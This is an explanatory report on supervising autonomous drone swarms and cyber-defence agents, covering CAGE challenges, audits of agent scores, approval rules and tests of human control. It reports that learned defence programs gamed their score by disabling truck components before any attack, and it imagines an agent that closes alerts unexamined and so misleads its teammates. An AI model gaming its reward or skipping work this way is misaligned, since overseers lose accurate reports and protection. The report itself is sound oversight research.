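Under the canary rules, which experts wrote by hand, every healthy drone broadcasts its identity number at each step. When malicious software displaces a drone's defence program, the drone stops broadcasting. Neighbours that notice the silence send out a "whistle" with the silent drone's number, and nearby drones then try to block or retake that drone.

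The learned programs improved by trial and error. Without messages between drones, they did worse than the simple canary rules, partly because they could observe only the present, while the canary rules kept track of which neighbours had gone quiet. Hicks and colleagues gave the learned programs that information, which raised their score from −7,617.8 to −6,884.4. The researchers achieved a larger gain by changing the training. They placed one learned program among 17 drones that followed the canary rules, then gradually added more learned programs.

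The best mixed team beat the rules by about 90 points, or one message in a hundred. Its learned programs also relied on the canary warnings, so the result is better evidence for the warning system than for learning. The simulated attacker used fixed strategies and never sent false canaries, though Hicks and colleagues expect real attackers to do so. In the field, a drone also goes silent when it has merely lost contact behind a tower. The score was also narrow because it counted a message about a casualty the same as any other.

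Other work does not show that either rules or learning is better in general. In CAGE Challenge 2, which involved a small company network, Kiely and colleagues found that the best defences used several learned programs and another program that chose among them. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that the best entry in CAGE Challenge 4 that did not rely on hand-written rules came fifth. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) found that programs that learned to send one another useful messages defended a network better than programs trained with an established method called QMix. All of these programs were small and trained for a single game, so their results are weak evidence of how the far more capable AI agents of late 2026 would perform.

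### A truck convoy with false positions

Blocking a drone's messages in CAGE Challenge 3 never made it crash, but a defence system for vehicles has to consider that it might. Cheah, Stone and colleagues tested Co-Decyber in a simulated military convoy with a driver in the first truck and an automated truck behind it (*Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, presented in October 2024). An attacker took over one component in the leading truck and used it to send false positions, which drew the convoy off course.

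Co-Decyber divides the defence among small programs attached to different parts of the truck. One can change a component's permissions, and others can disconnect it, filter its messages, cut its power or reset the navigation system. If a component has several of these programs, a coordinating program chooses between them.

The navigation system ignored any new position too far from its current estimate. This normally filters out errors, but once the system had accepted the attacker's false positions, it rejected the true ones. The defence therefore had to cut off the source of the false positions before resetting the navigation system.

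A truck that arrived on time with its cargo earned five points. Cheah and colleagues report that programs working alone earned these points every time. When two programs worked together against attacks from different components, they usually succeeded, but in one case they disconnected a distance sensor instead of the compromised satellite receiver and scored zero. Disconnecting a sensor that measures the gap to the truck in front could cause a collision.

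Early in training, the programs also learned to disable components before any attack began. This earned full points because the score did not penalise lost functions, so the researchers planned to add a measure of how much of the system stayed available. A defence program for a rescue swarm might similarly learn to keep drones grounded to protect them from hacking, unless its score also measures how well the swarm searches.

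Co-Decyber makes ten decisions a second, too many for a person to approve. It received its attack warnings from a simulated detector, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognise an attack by itself. In a rescue swarm, people could let the software ignore a drone's messages without asking for approval, since they can easily reverse that. A person should decide whether to cut power to a flying drone, unless the software is following a narrow rule that people have set in advance.

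### How well people recognise an attack

People can sometimes catch an attack that software has missed by comparing a drone's reported position with what its camera shows. In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 36 people supervised simulated drones and made 641 decisions about whether the camera view matched the map. Participants who compared road patterns were wrong 15 percent of the time, while those who used terrain or landmarks were wrong 19 to 20 percent of the time. *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) used the same test system and reported a success rate above 80 percent in 65 percent of sessions, but 17 percent of participants lost at least one drone through a wrong judgement.

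An error rate of about 17 percent can produce mostly false alarms when most drones are sound. Suppose an operator checks twenty drones, one of them compromised, and is as likely to misjudge a sound drone as a compromised one. The operator will probably catch the compromised drone but will also suspect about three sound ones, so only about one suspicion in five will be right. A second check is therefore worthwhile before anyone discards a drone. Elfar and colleagues also propose software that routes drones over distinctive ground and requests checks there, where people are more likely to judge correctly.

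Alerts also influence people's judgement, and a missing alert can mislead them more than a false one. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested 32 air-force officers supervising a ground robot. When an alert sounded without an attack, 95 percent of the officers' responses were highly desirable. When an attack came without an alert, they took longer, 17 percent of their responses were less desirable, and another 22 percent showed too much reliance on the system.

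Judging a whole swarm is harder than checking one drone's position. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot trouble in a simulated rescue swarm and decide whether faulty or malicious robots had caused it. Both tasks were difficult, and participants who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate. *Detecting Swarm Degradation* (2023) repeated an earlier experiment on flocking and again found that people were poor at noticing when robots had left the group and at estimating how many had left. So it makes more sense to ask an operator whether one camera view matches the map than whether the swarm looks healthy.

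### When the operator suspects a compromised drone

Suppose twenty drones are searching a flooded town, and one reports a row of houses as empty while its camera shows woodland. The operator doesn't need to know whether this is a fault or an attack before acting:

1. Pause anything irreversible that depends on the drone's reports, such as sending a boat away from the street.
2. Compare its camera view with the map, and send another drone to look, preferably one with a different kind of sensor.
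3. Tell the other drones to ignore its messages, and stop using it as a relay. Keep its data for the operator.
4. Mark every place it has cleared since its last successful check as unsearched, and search the occupied buildings again first.
5. Move it away from people and aircraft. If it does not respond, use the separate recall channel and warn any crews nearby.
6. Look for the same signs in drones with the same software or position source. If several show them, stop launching drones and ask the mission commander whether to recall the group.
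7. Save the logs before anyone resets the drone, and return it to the search only after a named person has approved it.

A suspect drone's report of a casualty may still be true, so the operator should treat it as a lead and get a second view before sending a crew into danger. The operator should disregard any report from it that a house is empty, because once the map shows the house as searched, nobody will go back to check it.

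Removing drones also has a cost. If an hour of searching remains and the operator removes three of the twenty drones, the other seventeen need almost 71 minutes. With four people still to find, each waits about five minutes longer on average, or 21 minutes in total. Now suppose that leaving three compromised drones in the search would hide one person for two hours. If $C$ is the delay from removing sound drones, $H$ the delay from trusting compromised ones, and $q$ the chance that the drones are compromised, removal causes less delay when

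$$q > \frac{C}{C + H} = \frac{21}{21 + 120} \approx 0.15$$

In this case, a 15 percent suspicion that the drones are compromised would be enough to ground them. The threshold rises to about 41 percent if another team will search the same houses within half an hour, because a false report could then delay finding someone by only 30 minutes. The mission commander can set these thresholds before launch. If the suspicion is below the threshold, the operator can leave the drones flying and have other drones repeat only their searches of occupied buildings.

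## Supervising software agents that defend networks

An attacker can disrupt drone patrols by breaking into the computers at their base instead of attacking the drones. TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, released *CAGE Challenge 4* in February 2024 as the successor to the drone-network competition. In this challenge, teams of software agents defend the base's computers against such attacks.

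### How a team of agents divides the work

The simulated network is divided by firewalls into zones, each with three to ten user computers and one to six servers. Four agents, spread across two military sites, protect one zone each, and a fifth protects all three zones at headquarters. Nobody defends the contractor's network that controls the drones. The attacker starts there and always keeps a foothold.

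Each agent receives alerts about its own part of the network. It can examine a computer more closely, set up a decoy service that genuine users would not use, remove malicious programs, restore the computer to a known good state, or block traffic to and from another zone. Blocking takes one time step, examining two, removing three and restoring five. Users cannot work on a computer while an agent restores it. An agent cannot cancel an action it has started.

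Ordinary work also sets off alerts, because each user action has a 1 percent chance of looking malicious. With one action per computer at every step, a network of 70 computers would produce about 350 false alerts in a 500-step run. An agent that examines every suspect computer before restoring it gives a real attacker two more steps, while one that restores immediately will often interrupt a user when there is no attack.

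Some of the agents can send each other eight-bit messages, enough for 256 meanings. In *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Popa, Taylor and Al Mallah (2026) trained agents with different jobs to communicate in a smaller simulation. Two agents watched and repaired computers, and a third could only block traffic and see what was already blocked. When one of the first two detected a scan, it alerted the third, which blocked that part of the network. In a version with an agent on every computer, some agents examined and restored their computers based solely on other agents' reports.

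This makes mistakes harder to trace, because the agent that acted may have no evidence of its own. Its log has to link the action to the message that prompted it, and that message to the original alert.

### How this differs from a robot swarm

A software agent can disconnect a computer before an analyst has finished reading the alert, whereas a drone needs time to reach a street. An organisation can also install the same agent on a thousand computers without buying new equipment, but this copies any mistake in the agent to all of them. The worst result of a wrong response is usually the loss of a service that hundreds of people need, rather than a physical crash.

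Stopping defence agents is also different from stopping a drone, which can land. If the agents stop, the attacker can carry on, and any computers the agents have disconnected stay disconnected. A stop button for defence agents therefore needs rules for what happens to existing blocks and who takes over the defence.

### What supervisors need

In 2023, the Alan Turing Institute and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published a report on autonomous cyber defence that drew on interviews with 23 experts. Three of the report's six requirements directly concern supervision. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a hospital.

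| Requirement | What it means | What the hospital's analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | The system records its decisions, actions and reasons for later review | A record of which alert led an agent to disconnect a ward's computer, and which rule allowed it |
| Directability | People can redirect or end the system's work | A way to reconnect the computer and stop other agents from disconnecting it again |
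| Observability | The system provides enough current data for people to understand the situation and judge its performance | A list of affected services, pending actions and parts of the network that no agent can see |

The other requirements are that agents adapt to new threats, work on networks that differ from those they were trained on, and are themselves secure. According to CSET, attackers could easily steal and study agents that run on the computers they protect. Agents in a separate data centre are safer from theft, but attackers may interfere with their connection to the network.

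### Three classes of action in a hospital

CSET suggests basing an agent's autonomy on how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do. A hospital could apply this by sorting actions into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Examine a computer, add a decoy, block one outside address | Act at once and log it |
| Disruptive | Disconnect an office computer | Act at once, on at most ten computers across the hospital and two per ward, for 30 minutes |
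| Critical | Disconnect or restore the patient-records server | Wait for the analyst on duty to approve |

The 30-minute window gives the analyst time to check the computer and either reconnect it or extend the block. If nobody has checked it by then, the system should call a second person, since reconnecting an infected computer automatically would undo the defence.

The limit of ten has to apply to the whole team. If each of a hundred agents could disconnect three computers, a faulty software update that looked like malware could take 300 offline without any agent breaking its own limit. An attacker might cause this deliberately, since skilled attackers can manipulate the data such agents rely on.

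Whether an agent should wait for approval depends on the chance $q$ that the attack is real, the cost $D$ of the delay if it is, and the cost $F$ of a false alarm. Acting at once costs less on average when

$$qD > (1-q)F$$

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that an alert is real. If an agent disconnects an office computer by mistake, one person loses half an hour. Waiting ten minutes during a real attack lets the intruder reach five more computers, each of which takes four hours to repair. If the agent disconnects the records server by mistake, 300 staff lose half an hour each, and every ten minutes of delay in a real attack on it means 100 hours of lost work.

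| Situation | Average cost of acting at once | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Office computer, ten-minute wait | 0.35 hours | 6 hours |
| Records server, ten-minute wait | 105 hours | 30 hours |
| Records server, one-hour wait | 105 hours | 180 hours |

Waiting for approval is therefore worthwhile for the records server, but only if someone answers quickly. A hospital without a night analyst would need a different rule. For instance, the agent could cut the server's internet connection while it waits, which might stop data theft but keep the records available on the wards. Comparing options by hours of work also leaves out harm to patients, so the hospital's clinicians should help set the rules.

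The right class for an action can change during the day. In CAGE Challenge 4, the defenders normally lose one point when a user's work fails in an operational zone, but they lose ten while that zone's mission is active. Similarly, restoring a computer in an operating theatre may be harmless at night but dangerous during surgery.

### Results of CAGE Challenge 4

Teams of agents started at zero and lost points when users could not work, when users reached a compromised service, or when the attacker disrupted a computer. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the competition in November 2026 in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. The scores below are averages per run, and the four ranked entries are from a field of 14.

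| Defence | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | −6,592.7 |
| First place | −113.8 |
| Second place | −118.5 |
| Fourth place, a hand-written loop | −167.3 |
| Fifth place, KEEP, a team of learned programs | −193.7 |

The loop examined each computer in turn and restored those with malicious files, according to its developers' notes, *CAGE 4 Submissions*. After the competition, researchers published H-MARL Expert, which has separate learned programs for jobs such as investigation and recovery. Its score of −129.5 would have placed third. Learned teams can therefore defend this network far better than no defence, but a simple routine did about as well.

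### What the audit found

Rice and colleagues closely reproduced the scores of KEEP and H-MARL, then examined what produced them. Random choices in KEEP's own programs accounted for about 89 percent of the variation between its runs. An average over 100 runs could easily be off by six points, more than the gap between first and second place.

The simulator also deducted a point every time a defender ordered a computer restored, a penalty missing from the published scoring tables. The penalty accounted for 41 percent of KEEP's lost points and for 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL in the audit, so most of that gap came from how often each ordered restores.

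The most important finding for supervision is that the simulator silently discarded any order sent to an agent that was still busy. Rice and colleagues discovered this while testing a scripted supervisor, which knew exactly which computers were infected and ordered agents to restore them. The supervisor at first sent each order immediately, but later sent orders only to idle agents. The table shows the results against a more aggressive attacker than the competition's.

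| | KEEP | H-MARL |
|---|---|---|
| Orders carried out when sent immediately | 60.5% | 35.8% |
| Orders carried out when sent only to idle agents | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Extra damage prevented when sent immediately | 48.7% | 14.0% |
| Extra damage prevented when sent only to idle agents | 67.3% | 58.7% |

H-MARL's agents were busy more of the time than KEEP's, so more of their orders were lost, which made H-MARL seem much harder to direct in the first results. A human supervisor whose screen shows only "order sent" could also mistake lost orders for an agent that is hard to direct. The screen needs to show whether the agent has accepted, queued, rejected or completed the order.

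Queuing orders helps but is not always enough. Keeping a queued order, rather than choosing a new one once the agent was free, made no detectable difference for KEEP but lowered H-MARL's score by about 30 points per run. A queued order may be out of date by the time the agent can carry it out, so the analyst should be able to change or withdraw it.

Against the competition's standard attacker, even this perfectly informed supervisor improved KEEP's score by only about 12 points and made no detectable difference to H-MARL's. People might still help, because the script could only order restores, while a person could also block traffic, notice that an agent had misunderstood the situation, or tell it that a server had become critical.

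The score also obscures how much KEEP disrupts users. KEEP restored 77 computers per run, but only 46 percent of them had an intruder just before the restore finished. The other 42 or so restores interrupted users without removing an intruder. A hospital would want to know this before buying such a system, even if its average score were good.

A high score is evidence of a good automatic defence against one scripted attacker. With the more aggressive attacker and no supervisor, H-MARL's score fell from −136 to −843. Because no analyst took part, the score does not show whether an analyst could notice a wrong action, understand it and stop it in time.

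### Experiments with people

Experiments with human analysts supervising defence agents are rare. The closest field test took place at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2022. *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise* (Blakely, Billings and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, in which three of six teams, chosen at random, received a prototype agent. Each team had several objectives, including monitoring a simulated local power grid, while trying to stop the other teams from achieving theirs. The researchers measured how long systems stayed up and asked participants about the agent. They concluded that its automated responses and its interaction with operators needed more work. With only three teams in each group, differences in team skill could easily hide an effect of the agent or be mistaken for one.

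Laboratory studies have more participants but simpler tasks. In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), 80 online participants each played 40 rounds of a defence game on a network with six points. Half saw a model's estimates of where the attacker would go next. Participants made the final choice in every round, so the study concerns advice to people rather than oversight of agents that act alone.

Other studies compare people with software or test people by themselves. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez) compared human defenders with a program that imitates human learning, with each doing the same task separately. *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) found that people defending a simulated network alone had more trouble with a fast attacker. That is a reason to automate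 some responses, but it does not show that the same people could supervise the automation.

The best evidence on errors comes from Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on drone intrusion alerts, in which explanations made people less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. Participants judged alerts one at a time, but a supervisor of defence agents also has to work out what several agents have already done, often in response to messages the supervisor never saw.

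Some tools make agents' behaviour easier to examine. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents an interface that shows an agent's picture of a simulated network beside the network's true state at each step. A developer could see, for example, that an agent restored a healthy computer because its picture wrongly showed an intruder there. The interface works only after training has finished and does not yet support teams of agents, and the paper reports no user study. On a real network the true state is unknown, so an analyst would need to check the agent's picture against independent evidence, such as readings from a second sensor or a manual inspection.

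Supervising agents also takes staff time. In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues list 29 functions of a security centre and find that most of the valuable ones already require close attention. They propose adding the supervision of agents as a thirtieth. If a centre gives this work to an analyst who is already busy, the analyst could lack the time to do it.

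### Machine speed or human approval

The argument for letting agents act alone is that some attacks finish before people can respond. On the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers released HermeticWiper, a program that makes computers unusable. Defenders analysed it within hours, but CSET notes that it was still disabling computers at least a month later.

Attackers have since automated more of their own work. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the US Army's research institute at West Point. In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using its Claude model to break into several networks with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that one person can launch such an attack with very little equipment, while defenders have to test their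 agents, connect them to existing systems and coordinate across an organisation.

The argument for requiring human approval is that a wrong response can do as much harm as an intruder, and that defenders do not always have to act immediately. CSET observes that copying large files takes time, and that even automated attackers may move slowly to avoid detection. Human defenders also rarely have full authority to act without approval, so requiring an agent to seek it is not unusual.

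*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) combines the two approaches in a hypothetical electricity substation. Software may isolate part of the computer network within milliseconds, but it needs a person's authorisation to operate physical switches or change the equipment that protects the grid. This division is sensible because it allows speed where an action is contained and requires judgement where an error could cut off people's power. Under this arrangement, the people who set the limits share responsibility for what the software does. They should record their reasons for the limits and review them after each incident.

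### Where organisations use defence agents

In 2023, CSET found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use that met its strict definition. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, a 2024 paper on defence research, reported a demonstration in which software defended a real network against a real attack at machine speed.

Security teams already use simpler automation, writing "playbooks" that disconnect or reinstall a computer without asking anyone when a known warning sign appears. But in November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that had learned its responses through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind KEEP and H-MARL. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe systems that choose their own responses without real-time human involvement as largely conceptual or at an early stage.

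Agents based on language models have advanced further in a related job, finding and repairing weaknesses before an attack. OpenAI's Aardvark, for example, reads program code, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and writes repairs. A developer can review these repairs before installing them, and waiting for human approval does much less harm than it would during an attack.

### Watching the group as well as each agent

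Agents trained to earn points can learn shortcuts, as the Co-Decyber programs did when they disabled a truck's components before any attack. In a team, one agent's shortcut can also mislead the others, because agents may rely entirely on a teammate's report, as some did in the simulation by Popa and colleagues.

If one agent learns to close alerts without examining the computers, even teammates that do their own work properly may treat infected computers as safe. A test of that agent alone might reveal the shortcut, but not how far the error would spread. The falling number of open alerts might even look like an improvement.

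An analyst can look for the problem by re-examining a random sample of closed alerts from across the team. If agents skipped the examination in 20 percent of cases, a sample of 20 would include at least one such case about 99 percent of the time. If they skipped it in only 2 percent, a sample of 20 would probably include none, so the checks have to continue after a clean result. When the analyst finds a skipped examination, they should check the agents that exchanged messages with the agent responsible and reopen the alerts those agents closed.

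## Testing whether operators really have control

Re-examining closed alerts tests the defence agents but not the analyst who supervises them. Judging a rescue operator by whether missions succeed has the same problem. Suppose a swarm works properly in 19 of 20 practice searches, and in the other a fault will leave someone unfound unless the operator corrects it. An attentive operator will have 20 successes, and one who never looks at the screen will have 19. To tell them apart, the rescue team has to plant faults and record what the operator knew and did.

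### What to measure

Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation, hiding the screen and asking participants what is going on. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 measurement tools using 14 earlier reviews. SAGAT, the best-known version of this pause test, had the most extensive evidence of validity, though the reviews also raised concerns about its usability. In a flight-simulator experiment reported in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, researchers paused the flight six times and asked 38 questions in total while participants faced away from the displays.

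The questions should cover all three parts of situation awareness. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* includes questions about which direction the robots are moving, how many have been disabled by hazards, and how many can get near the target in the next few seconds. In a flood search, the team could ask which occupied buildings no drone has searched, why a group has stopped, and where it will be in two minutes. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, each question should be relevant to the job and have a clear right answer. A question about the colour of the latest message, like one in the Swedish display study, tests memory more than control.

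An operator who answers well may still fail to act, so the team should also time the response to each fault from the moment the fault begins. The team should record when the operator notices, when the right order goes out and when the swarm responds, because a delay at each point has a different remedy. Missed faults must stay in the results. If an operator notices four faults after 20, 30, 30 and 40 seconds and misses a fifth, an average of 30 seconds leaves out the missed fault, which is the most important result.

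Tests of operator intervention need to measure both the share of faults the operator corrects and the share of interventions that were necessary. The first figure is not enough by itself, because an operator who interfered constantly might correct every fault. If an operator corrects 18 of 20 faults but also intervenes 12 times when nothing is wrong, they have corrected 90 percent of the faults, but only 60 percent of their interventions were necessary. In a simulator, the team can rerun a mission without an intervention to find out whether the swarm would have recovered by itself.

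Workload ratings help explain failures. When operators miss faults, a high rating suggests they have too many drones, while a low one suggests boredom, a poor display or poor training. An operator who has stopped checking may also report a low workload.

To test tracing, two reviewers who took no part in the mission can use the logs to work out separately who ordered each of 20 randomly chosen actions or set the rule behind it. They then ask that person what the swarm could not detect, what the action might have caused, and who should answer for it. An action fails the test if the reviewers cannot name anyone, or if the person they name thought someone else was responsible. The interviews are needed because, as Longo warns, transparency procedures may show control only on paper.

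### Asking people whether they felt in control

Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, proposed three measures of meaningful human control: how much control people feel they have, whether the team of people and machines follows written ethical guidelines, and whether its behaviour fits people's own moral values. They mainly explored the first, with seven health professionals doing a triage task similar to the one in Van den Bosch and colleagues' pandemic experiment.

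No validated questionnaire on control existed for such teams, so the researchers wrote eight statements and used the professionals' responses to start interviews. The professionals felt most in control when the software only advised and felt no control when it decided alone, although some thought it followed the values they had given it beforehand.

But many professionals changed their decision when the advisory software disagreed. They assumed its advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from the choices of ten non-experts. The professionals felt in control while misunderstanding where the advice came from, which is a strong reason not to rely on that feeling alone.

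A later proposal, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), keeps felt control and moral values but replaces the guidelines with "moral ability". Moral ability means having enough expertise, time and situation awareness to make the right decisions. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with a dog-shaped robot, and returned a week later to discuss their values.

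The soldiers felt less in control when they did not know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. Several also said that control should not mean approving many of the robot's activities. Van Diggelen and colleagues turned these comments into new design requirements. The trial shows that the approach can find problems early. It does not show that the approach can tell an acceptable system from an unacceptable one, because the researchers report no scores for the three measures.

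One way to test whether operators have control is to compare how much control they feel with how they behave. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a simulated car that steered itself towards a motorcyclist without warning. After each drive, participants rated their control and responsibility, and the researchers compared the ratings with the steering data. The more a driver and the automation pulled the wheel against each other, the less the driver felt the car understood their intentions. A team testing a swarm could similarly count how often operators repeat or reverse an order. George and colleagues regard their results as preliminary evidence for the method, because their participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community.

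### What the NATO groups propose

The six dimensions of control that Boardman and McNeish describe come from a NATO exploratory team. A later group, HFM-330, turned them into sample requirements for people who design or buy AI systems. One is that the system shall give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. Each project must work out its own value for the bracketed text and devise a test, which would probably involve users in a simulated or live setting.

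Boardman and McNeish report no trial of these requirements and say that specific methods need significant further work. NATO STO, the alliance's research organisation, also called for robust evaluation metrics in its summary of a 2024 symposium. In December 2025 it published HFM-330's final report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, HFM-330's report identifies 17 methods, ranging from design guidelines to situation-awareness metrics and training. Researchers have used some of these for decades, as the reviews of SAGAT show, but the group offers the set as a basis for further research rather than a finished test.

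### Planting faults

A rescue team can therefore borrow the measures but has to design its own test. In the test described below, the wrong map is mainly there to check whether the swarm tracks the facts, and the changed mission to check whether it tracks people's reasons.

| Fault | How to plant it | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong map | Remove an occupied building from the map | The operator notices it on camera and adds it to the search |
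| Silent robot | Stop one drone's reports but leave its symbol on the screen | The operator marks its unfinished streets as unsearched and sends another drone |
| Misleading alert | Give a bundle of clothes a high score as a casualty | The operator checks the image before asking for a boat |
| Changed mission | Report that the school is empty and people are trapped in a block of flats | The operator redirects the drones and checks that they go |
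| Failed stop order | Withhold the order from two of twenty drones | The operator notices two missing confirmations, keeps the helicopter away and uses the separate recall channel |

Some runs should contain no fault, or operators will learn to expect one. George and colleagues included a failure in every automated drive, each under two minutes long, and told drivers beforehand that the system might cause collisions. The design produced plenty of data on how people correct a failure, but little on whether they would notice one after an uneventful hour.

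A team can test this by letting a search run normally for 70 minutes before a drone falls silent. Sixty such tests of 90 minutes each take 90 hours, compared with ten hours for sixty ten-minute tests. A reasonable compromise is to keep most tests short and repeat a few of the same faults after a long quiet period to measure how much slower the operators become.

Shift changes need their own test. Testers can make a drone stop reporting just before the handover, wait until the outgoing operator has noticed, and question the incoming operator as soon as they take over. If the incoming operator does not know about the silent drone, the handover has failed, even if the drone starts reporting again by itself. *Team Metrics* (2024), on several people controlling several drones, similarly argues for measuring coordination and readiness across the whole team.

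### From simulation to full scale

The tests should start where a missed fault cannot hurt anyone:

1. **Simulation.** The team tries every fault on many operators, including faults that would be too dangerous in flight. Building a realistic site need not take long. Hunt and colleagues say that an operator could recreate the site of a recent disaster in their HARIS simulator within five minutes.
2. **Recorded data.** The operator watches footage and radio data from earlier flights, with real smoke, glare and lost messages. A recording can't respond to orders, so this stage tests noticing and diagnosis but not correction.
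3. **Small field trial.** Three to five drones fly over closed ground, with mannequins as casualties and a safety pilot for each drone. For the failed stop order, the software withholds the operator's order from one drone, but the safety pilot keeps a separate stop that works.
4. **Full scale.** An ordinary crew works a whole shift with the full number of drones, including a handover and some hours of darkness. The team plants only faults that the safety crew can contain.

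The team should test some of the same faults at every stage. If operators notice a silent drone after 20 seconds in the simulator but after 90 in the field, the simulator results are too optimistic, and the team should find out why before it adds more drones. When developers retrain or adapt the software, the team should repeat the tests in the simulator.

### How many tests are enough

Imagine that operators correct the planted fault in all 60 tests. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes the chance 5 percent:

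$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

A perfect score on the 60 tests is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent. A single failure would raise that limit to about 8 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent would take 299 tests without a failure. The limit applies only to the mixture of faults tested. If the team divides the 60 tests equally among five faults, only twelve will test the silent drone, and even if all twelve succeed, the failure rate for that fault could be as high as 22 percent.

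Repeated tests on one operator are not independent. Suppose one operator in five never learned to recognise a silent drone and always misses it, while the rest always catch it. A team that tests one randomly chosen operator 60 times has an 80 percent chance of a perfect score, although the failure rate across its staff is 20 percent. If it tests ten operators six times each, the chance of a perfect score falls to about 11 percent.

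A rough correction converts the number of tests $n$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tests per operator and $r$ is how strongly one operator's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With ten operators, six tests each and $r = 0.4$, the 60 tests are worth about 20 independent ones, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent. The team has to assume a value for $r$ or take it from earlier tests, because it cannot be estimated from a perfect score. Where possible, testing more people is better than testing the same people more often.

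### Choosing the setting and the participants

Online studies can recruit hundreds of people cheaply and assign them to groups at random, so they are good for comparing two displays. They are weaker evidence that operators have control. The HARIS demonstration scores untrained users on speed and accuracy but does not test what they understood. Participants in the swarm-size study by Hunt and colleagues watched seven-second clips, which are too short for anyone's attention to drift.

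A simulator lets researchers repeat the same fault with every operator and pause to ask questions, but it contains only the problems that somebody thought to include. Field exercises can expose others, such as the stale positions and falling drones in the CCAST exercise. But they allow fewer runs, and the weather and crew may change between runs.

Pausing a test to question the operator is harder in the field, because drones in the air keep using their batteries. Researchers can instead ask questions while the operator works, although this adds to the workload, or have a second operator take over while the first one answers. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military staff exercise that paused at two set times each day for participants to answer questions on their screens. Set times are practical, but participants may prepare for them.

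The choice of participants can bias the result in either direction. Novices may make a system look worse than it would after training, or hide its faults by accepting suggestions that an expert would question. Developers tend to make it look better because they know its quirks, and this weakens the CCAST results. Even a perfect result proves little if the sample is small. If all seven health professionals in the triage study had caught a planted fault, the true failure rate could still have been 35 percent.

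Without a proper comparison, it is hard to know what caused a result. Van der Waa and colleagues gave everyone the conditions in the same order, with the fully autonomous software last, so tiredness or practice may partly explain why participants felt less in control. Varying the order would have separated these effects from the effect of the software. A swarm test also needs runs without an operator, because otherwise testers may mistake the operator's corrections for the robots' own, or the reverse.

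### An acceptance table

The table combines the measures and faults for a hypothetical flood search with twenty drones. Its thresholds are illustrative and do not come from any standard or study. A team would set its own based on how quickly a delay causes harm.

| Requirement | Measure | Test | Sign of failure (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swarm's work reflects the facts | Time until the search plan is right | Wrong map | The missing building is still off the search list after 5 minutes |
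| The swarm follows the mission's purpose | Share of the redirected drones on the new task | Changed mission | Under 95% after 2 minutes |
| The operator understands the situation | Correct answers during pauses | Random pauses, some after a quiet hour | Under 80%, or the operator cannot name an unsearched care home |
| The operator can predict the swarm | Correct forecasts of the next 2 minutes | Pauses during a change of task | Under 75% |
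| The operator has time to act | Time to notice and correct a fault | Silent robot during the busiest period | Over 2 minutes in more than 1 test in 20 |
| The operator uses independent judgement | Misleading alerts accepted, needless interventions | True and misleading alerts in random order | Over 10% accepted, or over 20% of interventions needless |
| The operator can stop the swarm | Time until every drone has stopped or the operator has flagged it as still moving | Failed stop order | Any drone unaccounted for after 30 seconds |
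| The workload is bearable | Operator's rating, age of the oldest casualty alert | A whole shift with a peak and a quiet period | Rating above 70 out of 100, or an alert older than 2 minutes |
| Control survives a handover | Incoming operator's answers about open problems | Fault just before a shift change | Any open casualty alert or silent drone unknown to the new operator |
| Someone informed answers for each action | Share of actions that reviewers can trace | Random sample of 20 actions, with interviews | Any action that affected a casualty has no informed person behind it |

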